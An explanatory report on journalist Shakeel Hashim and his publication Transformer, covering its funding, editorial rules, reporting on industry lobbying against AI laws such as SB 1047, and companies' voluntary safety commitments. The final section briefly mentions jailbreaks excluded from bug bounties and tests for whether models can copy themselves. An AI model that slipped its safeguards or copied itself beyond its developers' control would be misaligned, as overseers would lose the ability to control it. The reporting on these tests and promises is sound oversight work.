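# Shakeel Hashim and Transformer: reporting on AI policy and AI companies' safety promises

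## Who is Shakeel Hashim, and who pays for Transformer?

Shakeel Hashim is a London-based journalist who edits Transformer, an online publication about the politics of advanced artificial intelligence. He launched it publicly in 2024 as a weekly newsletter that he wrote mostly alone, and it now has several reporters. Much of its reporting covers how companies and investors lobby against AI laws, and whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

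The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, publishes Transformer. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), a foundation that also funds research and advocacy on the risks of AI. Hashim used to run communications for a leading charity in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to the foundation. Critics of journalism funded by Tarbell have mostly criticized these connections.

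### Before Transformer

In his biography on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's public discussion site, Hashim lists jobs at Finimize, a financial news service; Protocol, a technology news site where he was a journalist and growth manager; and The Economist, where he was news editor. He then became head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Effective altruism goes back to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). They urged donors to use data and reason to do the most good they can. Some members later argued that preventing pandemics, nuclear war or runaway AI should come before nearer causes, a view they call longtermism.

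Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the movement's biggest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud, of which he was later convicted. The collapse left the Centre for Effective Altruism badly exposed, as Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) listed it among the largest grantees of Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. On 12 November, the Centre said in its *Statement on recent events* (2022) that if FTX executives had defrauded customers, they had acted against the movement's principles. Max Dalton, who then ran the Centre, signed the statement, which does not name Hashim.

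Hashim told members on the forum to expect to hear less from their organisations than they wanted, because of the legal risk, the facts still coming in and everyone being overworked. A colleague wrote in *Media attention on EA (again)* (2022) that Hashim was handling communications for the whole movement, and one reader asked in the comments what would keep his work serving the movement if its interests and the Centre's diverged. Another member asked about Wytham Abbey, an English country house that the Centre's parent group had bought that April. Hashim answered that the money came from a large grant for that purpose, and that none of it came from FTX or anyone affiliated with it.

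He also criticised allies sharply. In January 2023 reports emerged that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had offered a grant to a foundation tied to a far-right Swedish newspaper. Writing for himself, not the Centre, Hashim demanded a full explanation. The Institute replied that it had rejected the grant after looking into the recipient. Hashim apologised for his haste but still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far. The Institute later became one of the Tarbell Center's smaller funders. Around the time of the dispute, Hashim also wrote that he agreed with members who thought the Centre cared too much about public relations, which was unusual for its head of communications to say publicly.

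### From private digest to newsroom

Hashim sent a private weekly summary of AI news to several hundred people in government, academia and non-profits for about a year before opening it to everyone in 2024. At the public launch he added four pieces of his own, including one on Meta's AI lobbyists and one on the safety-minded staff who had been leaving OpenAI, so he covered both of his main subjects from the first week.

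In Transformer's launch post, Hashim called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated", on the model of The Economist. He said that AI is a very big deal, that governments need to regulate it, and that the people with power over it need more scrutiny. He also listed his conflicts of interest. He was supported by the Tarbell programme, which Open Philanthropy partly funded, he had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he had advised many AI safety organisations on communications. He wrote that neither funder had any control over the newsletter, but that there was potential for bias.

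Around September 2025, Hashim announced an expansion that Transformer called "Transformer 2.0". Jasper Jackson joined from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had written for Vox and Wired, became the San Francisco Bay Area reporter, and Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new section for outside opinion. Transformer's staff list now also includes Veronica Irwin, who covers policy, mainly in Washington, and Oliver Kemp, who looks after audience. Hashim very likely wrote any Transformer article from 2024 himself, but one from 2026 may be by Irwin, Ford or a freelance writer, and the staff say openly that they do not agree on everything.

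They do work from a common premise. Transformer holds that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is on the cusp of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, for instance by doing nearly everything a human can do. It also holds that such AI might pose risks to society as a whole. It doesn't claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen, only that the chances over the coming decades are big enough to take seriously. A fairly sceptical reader could accept that. Hashim's launch post went further by asserting a need for regulation, which does not follow from the premise alone and is not among Transformer's listed core views.

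### The case for covering a hypothetical

Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, interviewed Hashim at a researchers' workshop in autumn 2024 and published the conversation in January 2025 as *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*. In it, Hashim complains that too little money goes into press coverage of AI and that reporters do not engage enough with what AI researchers believe.

Hashim was glad that national newspapers had hired AI reporters, but his impression from talking to AI reporters was that they wanted to do much more than they had the people or the time for. He blamed this mainly on journalism's poor finances. It was made worse by how quickly AI was changing, since a newsroom needs time to build up a desk.

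The second complaint is about how journalists treat forecasts of AI that can do all or nearly all of what a human can. Many people in the industry think such AI is possible and perhaps close. At the workshop, Hashim heard people give a small but real chance that it would arrive by the end of the following year. Most journalists doubt that it is possible at all, and many take talk of short timelines for marketing. Hashim thinks their scepticism is justified, because technologists have often promised to change the world and often it was, in his word, "bullshit". But he is sure that the people making these forecasts mean what they say. If they are right, the consequences will be enormous, so reporters should treat the forecast as a serious hypothetical and work through what such a system would do to the economy, elections, the climate and the risk of catastrophe.

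Filan remarked to Hashim that magazines run sympathetic profiles of people who fear AI, but he doubted that the New York Times had recently run a column on whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would be better at averting an AI catastrophe. Such a column appeared a few days after the recording. Hashim thought journalists treat these beliefs as interesting oddities. Filan compared this to how writers profile Christians who expect the end times but never write columns on which candidate would hasten the second coming.

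That comparison is awkward for Hashim's argument. People who believe in the end times are sincere too, so sincerity alone can't justify covering a forecast as political news. It doesn't rule out marketing either, since an executive can believe a forecast and also use it to raise money. Hashim's argument depends on there being some reason to think the forecast might be correct, and in the interview he says only that there are lots of good reasons.

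He had been more specific in December 2024, in *The media reckons with AGI*, an essay for Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental work. Hashim pointed to the rate of progress and to systems that already beat humans at some PhD-level tasks. He also cited Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, researchers outside the companies, and Meta's Yann LeCun, a long-time sceptic who by then expected AGI within a decade or two. He asked newsrooms to stop treating AGI as a publicity stunt, put far more reporters on it, and examine what a world with AGI might look like, including how police forces and armies would use it.

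The essay opens with an analogy to climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about global warming, and Hashim writes that for decades afterwards journalists gave false balance to a settled question. The parallel is loose, because Hansen was describing warming that instruments had already recorded, whereas AGI in 2024 was a prediction about a machine nobody had built. Many of the people predicting it worked for companies that hoped to sell it, and Hashim concedes that they could be wrong. His better argument doesn't depend on their being right. If almost everyone who thinks hard about AGI works at an AI company, the companies will make decisions for everybody else without much scrutiny.

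Hashim described two remedies to Filan and was working on both. The Tarbell Center, named after Ida Tarbell, the reporter who investigated Standard Oil, ran three programmes at the time. Its fellowship trained people early in their careers and placed them in newsrooms. Its residencies gave experienced reporters time to learn a subject; one resident was moving from covering cryptocurrency, and another was going to cover AI in China. Its grants, which Hashim directed, paid freelance and staff journalists for projects that needed more time than an editor could usually spare, such as work on AI harms, AI companies' policy efforts or underfunded regulators.

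Hashim's other remedy was Transformer. He wanted its weekly digest to cover each important development in about a sentence, because he thought nobody could keep up otherwise. He wanted his own articles to draw attention to neglected stories and to explain simply arguments that people in the field know but have never written down clearly, such as those about compute thresholds. These are rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He also mentioned an article he wrote with Garrison Lovely on misleading claims about SB 1047, a Californian AI bill.

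### The money and the rules

Transformer names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder. Coefficient Giving began as a way to manage the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants drawn from public sources, records about $26 million in grants to the Tarbell Center as a whole between 2022 and autumn 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of that, or 89 per cent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000. The database omits several funders named in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Coefficient Giving's true share is therefore probably somewhat lower, but only very large unrecorded gifts would change it much.

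Tarbell has grown quickly on this money. In 2025 it planned to give $350,000 in reporting grants, according to its fundraising page on Manifund. In October 2026 it pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for a new fund that will make grants to whole newsrooms (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Semafor). The grants can pay for new reporting teams, media ventures and series about AI (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

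Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) includes rules meant to keep donors from influencing its coverage. Funders do not choose stories or see them before publication. Transformer promises to disclose the funding when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. It takes no advertising or sponsorship and no payment from companies for coverage. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, or funds that specialise in AI. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. Transformer sends the claims to anyone an article criticises before publication and gives them a chance to respond.

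These rules are strict for a small publication, but they have two gaps that matter here. The promise to disclose covers Transformer's funders but does not mention other groups they fund, and Coefficient Giving funds many of the organisations that argue for AI regulation. Friendships are also exempt, and Hashim spent years working among the people who run such organisations. Although Transformer says it is editorially independent of its publisher, Tarbell, Hashim sits on Tarbell's leadership team.

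### The dispute over funded journalism

The loudest complaints have concerned Tarbell's fellows at other outlets. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC. By Tani's account, the company objected to the source of the funding, not the reporting itself. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell had taken money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. OpenAI had a point, even though the Institute's gift comes to less than one per cent of Tarbell's recorded funding. Readers of a story about pressure on an organisation should know if that organisation helps to pay the reporter, and NBC added a disclosure only after OpenAI complained.

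The Washington Examiner, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and reported that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It gave no counts, didn't compare the fellows' topics with those of other AI reporters, and alleged no factual errors. The subjects it treated as suspect include deepfakes, cheating, chatbots that encourage self-harm and the electricity use of data centres, which any AI reporter would cover. These aren't the donors' main worries either. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the public worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs while the billionaires talk about extinction. A subsidy can decide which beats survive in a shrinking newsroom, so the Examiner made a stronger point when it noted that NBC had announced big layoffs a month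 after taking on a fellow whose salary somebody else paid.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, made the broadest charge in November 2025, when he blamed American distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from effective altruist donors, above all Open Philanthropy. He drew on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimated that such donors had spent more than $1 billion on AI risk. He did not name Tarbell in the remarks that Roytburg reported. He cited polls as evidence that the money had changed minds: 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But the two countries also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, so the polls don't show whether the donors contributed to the gap. Open Philanthropy responded that it sees huge potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks.

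Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that a strict firewall separates the funding from what fellows write, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media confirmed that the fellows report to editors at those outlets. Crosson also said that OpenAI was trying to discredit a story whose findings it had not addressed.

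The firewall does not answer every objection. The Dossier's hostile June 2026 article, *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, is mostly invective, but one of its arguments deserves a reply. Tarbell's judges choose which proposals get grants, and its staff decide when the judges disagree. The people who choose the reporters and projects influence the coverage even if they never edit the copy. Crosson's assurance concerns what happens after those choices are made.

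The critics have shown that a few donors with a known view of AI pay for a noticeable share of the reporting on it, and that readers have not always been told. They have established very little about whether the coverage is slanted, because none of them compared the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat without Tarbell money. Tani, who thinks editors should hesitate before accepting such fellows, also writes that they have produced real scoops, including stories favourable to AI and stories critical of Anthropic, which opponents accuse the donors of favouring. The evidence in the fellows' favour is also thin. Marius Hobbhahn, whose research Tarbell reporters have covered, wrote on Manifund that they come better prepared and make fewer factual errors than their senior colleagues, but he was recommending a donation at the time.

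Unlike a fellow at NBC, Transformer has no outside editor independent of its donors, and its main funder is one foundation with strong views on the subject. But Transformer publishes its premise and the name of its main funder, and it has criticised political committees on the AI safety side as well as the industry's. Its funding is a good reason to check its stories against the documents and the replies of the people in them.

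### Some policy terms

Those stories use a few recurring terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Voluntary commitments are public, legally non-binding safety promises that companies made to governments, chiefly at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In American politics, preemption means a federal rule overriding state laws on the same subject. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

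## What has he reported about lobbying against AI laws?

Hashim's reporting on lobbying runs from California's AI bill SB 1047 in 2024 to the congressional elections of November 2026. His harshest article about the bill, written with the journalist Garrison Lovely, accused the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of lying to stop it.

### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes involving future AI models, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did more than $500 million of damage, or mass deaths from a weapon of mass destruction. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says the final version covered developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one, which means training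 an existing model further.

These developers had to take reasonable care in writing and following a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, have an outside audit every year and be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control. The state's attorney general could sue only when a disaster had happened or was imminent. An earlier version had allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, but legislators dropped this at the request of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They changed other parts of the bill too, so an accurate claim about it from June could be out of date by the end of August.

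### Andreessen Horowitz's claims

Hashim and Lovely (2024) wrote in *Lies and deception* that a16z had built its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies". The firm did not respond to their request for comment, but it had already defended several of its public statements in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, citing the bill section by section (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Jaikumar Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, signed the letter.

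The firm had said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the hazardous purposes in the bill. This was false. The bill then required "reasonable assurance", which, under its text, "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings found that similar claims by other opponents were also false. Ramaswamy did not repeat the claim to Wiener. He quoted the clause about certainty and complained, fairly, that the bill was vague because it never explained what, short of certainty, would be enough. Legislators later replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a less demanding standard that courts have applied for centuries.

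The argument about open models is much more evenly balanced. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and its developer then has no way to switch off the copies. a16z said the bill's shutdown rule would therefore kill open-source AI. Hashim and Lovely called this false and quoted Wiener, who said the bill had never required developers to keep shutdown powers over "derivative models no longer in their control". But Ramaswamy's objection was about the original model. The bill as amended on 20 June applied the rule to derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer", but applied it to "a covered model" without that limit.

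Brookings, which harshly criticized the bill's opponents elsewhere, called this claim "more ambiguous" for that reason. Wiener's reading was probably the intended one, since unmodified copies counted as derivatives. Still, legislators thought the wording needed tightening and added the missing limit in the final amendments. Hashim and Lovely should have told readers about the gap.

a16z had warned that developers would face civil and "in some cases criminal liability" under the bill. This was literally true in the summer of 2024, because developers would have had to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. Hashim and Lovely objected that the firm didn't mention that only people who intentionally lied to the government were at risk. Ramaswamy replied that company officers would be swearing to guesses, and could face prosecution for omitting "some dire consequence, regardless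 of likelihood". That is hard to reconcile with the legal test in the same letter, which requires knowledge of the facts. His better point was that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates useless. The final bill replaced the penalty of perjury with civil penalties.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter that went further, saying that developers could be jailed merely for failing to foresee how people would misuse their products. That claim was false, and Hashim and Lovely correctly attribute it to Y Combinator, not a16z.

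The last big claim was that SB 1047 would burden startups. Hashim and Lovely answered that models costing more than $100 million are "hardly the domain of small companies". Ramaswamy countered that several startups in a16z's portfolio had raised well over $100 million. But a startup that raises that much doesn't necessarily spend it on training one model, and the three existing models he listed as above one of the bill's computing thresholds came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. He also predicted that the threshold would cover many startups as computing got cheaper, but according to Brookings, legislators had added the $100 million minimum to prevent that. He was right that the clause he quoted on fine-tuned models set a minimum amount of computing power but no minimum cost. The final bill added a $10 million minimum for those models.

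### Were they lies?

A statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Wiener wrote to a16z on 1 July to correct its claims, so from then on the firm knew that the bill's sponsor disputed them, but it could still have thought he was wrong. A lawyer may sign arguments he doubts, but a long letter that argues from the bill's text is poor evidence of lying.

Hashim and Lovely's strongest evidence comes from a different campaign. In November 2023 a16z told President Biden in an open letter that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their outputs, had been "resolved". A senior Google DeepMind researcher who studies the inner workings of models called this "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, later retracted the claim but left it pinned to the top of his Twitter profile for months. Hashim and Lovely say he confessed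 to a lie, but by retracting the claim he admitted only that it was wrong. Leaving it pinned is still hard to excuse.

The article shows that a16z made a false claim about proof and misleading ones about startups and criminal liability. It does not show that the people who made these claims knew they were false, so "lies" was too strong a word for the evidence. One of the article's smaller rebuttals also fails. The firm had said the bill was written without serious help from AI experts. Hashim and Lovely replied that the researcher Dan Hendrycks had contributed and that more than a hundred researchers at AI companies later supported the bill, but that later support is little evidence of who helped draft it.

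### From a16z to OpenAI

Hashim and Lovely also describe how false claims spread from a16z through "more reputable people". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI. She did not disclose that a16z had invested in her company. Several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would require companies to follow nonexistent federal guidance. A sponsor of the bill replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. Nancy Pelosi cited Li and the representatives when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the representatives in its own opposition letter.

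Pelosi's and OpenAI's citations are on record, but the evidence for the start of the chain is weaker. Li's claim matched a16z's and she had a financial tie to the firm, but Hashim and Lovely offer no evidence that she got the claim from a16z, and anyone reading the June text might have reached the same conclusion. The representatives' mistake about federal guidance was not among the a16z claims in the article. Opponents mostly passed on to one another the fact that respected people were against the bill. That is worth reporting because it can make a few arguments look like a broad consensus, but it is different from five parties in turn passing on one firm's false claim.

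Ramaswamy made other objections that Hashim and Lovely did not examine. He argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, that existing laws already banned the worst harms, and that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Hashim and Lovely acknowledged that a reasonable case against the bill exists, and named Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics who argued in good faith. Their article is useful for checking a16z's claims, but readers would need other sources to decide whether SB 1047 was a good bill.

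Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. A year later, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said he had "buckled under industry pressure". The industry did pressure him, and a16z had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, but the claim that the pressure changed his mind is a guess.

### Ads from the American Edge Project

Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reported that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, ran more than 150 Facebook ads against AI regulation between February and June 2024, at a cost of $150,000 to $190,000. (The article has no byline, but Hashim was writing Transformer mostly alone that year.) The figures come from Meta's public Ad Library, which shows who paid for a political ad on its platforms, with ranges for the cost and the audience. The ads warned that regulation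 would hurt small businesses and let China overtake America. Many asked readers to send their representatives a template letter against "anti-innovation legislation", without naming a bill.

Transformer reported that between 6 and 7.5 million people had viewed the ads. The number of people was probably lower, because Meta's ad library counts each time an ad appears on a screen, so one person who saw five ads is counted at least five times.

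The headline's description of the group as "Meta-funded" is based on donations made years before the 2024 ads. Tax records and reporting by CNBC showed that Meta gave the group $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The article says that the group received another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from a source it did not have to name. It is reasonable to suspect that Meta paid for the 2024 ads, since it was opposing AI regulation in its own name at the time, but nobody has shown who did. Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, did not dispute the figures. He responded that China has a $1.4 trillion plan to supplant the United States in technology and that his group was informing people of the threat. Meta did not comment.

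### SB 53, the RAISE Act and preemption

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li for advice on regulating AI. They recommended much of what he had just rejected but hardly discussed legal liability. Wiener based a milder bill, SB 53, on their report. It required the largest developers to publish model cards and safety policies, and to follow those policies. It also protected whistleblowers. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million a year and removed a requirement that developers undergo independent audits starting in 2030. Transformer pointed out that enforcement would then depend almost entirely on an insider choosing to speak up.

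The lobbying had become quieter, with companies complaining mostly in private about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An unsigned Transformer article gave the bill decent odds. It quoted Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and since advised the White House on AI, as putting the chance of a signature by the end of September 2025 at about 75 per cent. The bill became law that autumn. Transformer published a correction to the article, which had wrongly stated that the bill had already passed the state assembly.

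The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. It required them to follow safety protocols and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called it "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. The American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, reportedly planned to spend at least six figures fighting it and similar bills. Anthropic's Jack Clark also worried that the bill might hurt smaller companies.

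Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* predicted that the New York bill would be "the new SB 1047". The bill did face similar lobbying, but it became law in a weakened form, whereas SB 1047 was vetoed. In December, Transformer reported exclusively that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the bill's entire text with the wording of SB 53. That report has no byline, so it can't be credited to Hashim.

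Hashim's byline is on the main stories about preemption. In 2025 lobbyists for Meta, Google and Microsoft backed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, but it had failed by September. Supporters tried again in November. On 19 November Hashim published a draft executive order under which President Trump would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. On 3 December, after the second attempt in Congress had failed, he published an article headlined *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. By 12 December Trump had signed an executive order. Hashim had been right about Congress, but the industry could also get help from the president, as his scoop on the draft order had shown.

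### Leading the Future and its consultants

By then, the industry had begun to spend on elections. In August 2025, Hashim covered the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and advocacy groups, in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. The network started with more than $100 million, and its backers included a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway. Hashim said its aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, instead said they support candidates who want a national framework that creates jobs and protects users.

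Hashim's most detailed story about the people involved is *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, from January 2026. Nathan Leamer, who ran Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, had commented on technology policy for years as head of a non-profit called the Digital First Project. Hashim found that no such organisation legally existed. Leamer told him it was a project within American Resolve, a registered non-profit. A vice-president of Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy that Moffatt co-founded, had set up American Resolve in 2022. Leamer was also a vice-president at Targeted Victory at the time.

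Hashim then read American Resolve's tax filings. The group spent $266,405 in 2022, of which $200,405 went to Targeted Victory, and $399,473 in 2023, of which $344,038 went to the consultancy. Targeted Victory therefore received 82 per cent of the group's spending over the two years. The filings describe the payments as being for media and field services. Consultancies often pass much of that kind of money on to whoever carries the ads, so it isn't clear how much Targeted Victory kept. Hashim wrote only that American Resolve "appears to be" a channel for funding the firm, and he alleged no crime. Leamer responded by attacking the funding of Transformer and its staff, but did not dispute the numbers.

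In June 2026, Transformer published *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, which credits Hashim only with additional reporting. OpenAI had just published a post distancing itself from the super PAC, to which Brockman and his wife had given $25 million. But in May, Leamer had told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than him.

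Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI, and that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC but was no longer involved. When Transformer asked whether Lehane had picked Vlasto to help run the super PAC, neither organisation denied it. Leamer's messages are good evidence of how a senior figure in the network thought about its backers, but not of a payment, and he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman.

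### Hidden donors on the safety side

Transformer has also scrutinised Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, but it funds three super PACs, which must name theirs. Anthropic had publicly given it $20 million on condition that none of the money was used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* therefore concluded that the $5.5 million the group had already given its super PACs must have come from other donors, whom voters could not identify. The unsigned article added that Leading the Future's super PAC names all its donors, though Build American AI does not. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

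Transformer's later story *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* covered a primary that Manny Rutinel won. The Latino Victory Fund had reported spending $1 million on ads for him and $1 million on ads against his opponent. Public First had given the fund money, but voters could not learn this before election day. That week Public First announced that it had raised $80 million in all, which Transformer noted nobody could confirm. Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

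### The November 2026 midterms

By October Hashim thought Leading the Future was failing. He alone signed the opening item of Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), which reported that the network had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that Brockman had pulled a $25 million gift after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Hashim said Transformer's reporting had reportedly helped fuel the backlash. The network had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who lost a congressional primary in New York.

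Hashim did not count that as much of a success, because the winner, Micah Lasher, has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. That judgment seems hasty. If the aim was to discourage politicians from sponsoring AI laws, beating the sponsor of one could still do that, regardless of the winner's views.

He also predicted that Leading the Future would make no big moves before the vote. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Matt Sledge's analysis of campaign filings in The Intercept, fits that prediction. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still held $34 million.

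The election results were poor for the industry. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. She counted the two industries' money together, so her totals can't show how the AI money did by itself. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

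Hashim was more cautious. Before the vote, in his signed section of *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), he cited a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. He thought AI mattered mainly because it added to worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. The day after the Democrats' sweep, he wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

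That is probably right, but it weakens his October explanation of Leading the Future's troubles. He had attributed them mainly to voters' desire for AI regulation, which he said no amount of money could overcome. In a Democratic landslide, most Republicans in close races would have lost whoever paid for their ads. His view of the consequences is better supported. More than 30 local measures to restrict data centres passed, and he expects the new Congress to be much more likely to pass strong AI laws.

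## What has he found about AI companies' safety promises?

While legislators argued over binding rules, AI companies in the United States operated mainly under their own safety promises. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made the White House commitments in July 2023, and nine more signed later. Sixteen organisations signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

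Hashim and his colleagues have repeatedly compared AI companies' safety promises with what the companies did. They found companies keeping promises weakly, late or not at all. Most of this reporting holds up, but the promises are often worded so loosely that a breach is hard to prove.

### The bug bounty problem

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (July 2024), by Lynette Bye, reviewed the companies' commitments a year after they made them. Bye disclosed that her partner worked at Google DeepMind. Her main source, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts, told her that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

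His best example was bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who find and report faults. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to "include AI systems in their existing bug ...". A company could meet the second option by paying people who find a security flaw in its chatbot's website, even if it paid nothing to someone who got the chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

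Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's bounties excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that even a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". He was more critical of OpenAI, whose programme excluded all issues with its models.

He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger that the White House text lists by name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. A company whose models trailed the best could also argue that it did not have to run such a test, because the testing promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Bye did not discuss this possible defence.

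Several people told Bye that the commitments were still a good first step, because companies could act on them faster than legislators could pass a law. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did not think anyone could rely on voluntary testing alone forever, and said outside assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Bye relied on a few experts and examples. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the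 rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports work out at 17.)

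A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, so a missing report breaks that promise. But they had not promised to publish anything about how they guard their weights, and a company with excellent security might have good reasons to keep quiet. Some of the sixteen companies do little model development, so they have few weights to guard. The 17 per cent is therefore weak evidence that companies are breaking their promise on security, though it is good evidence that the public can't check whether they are keeping it.

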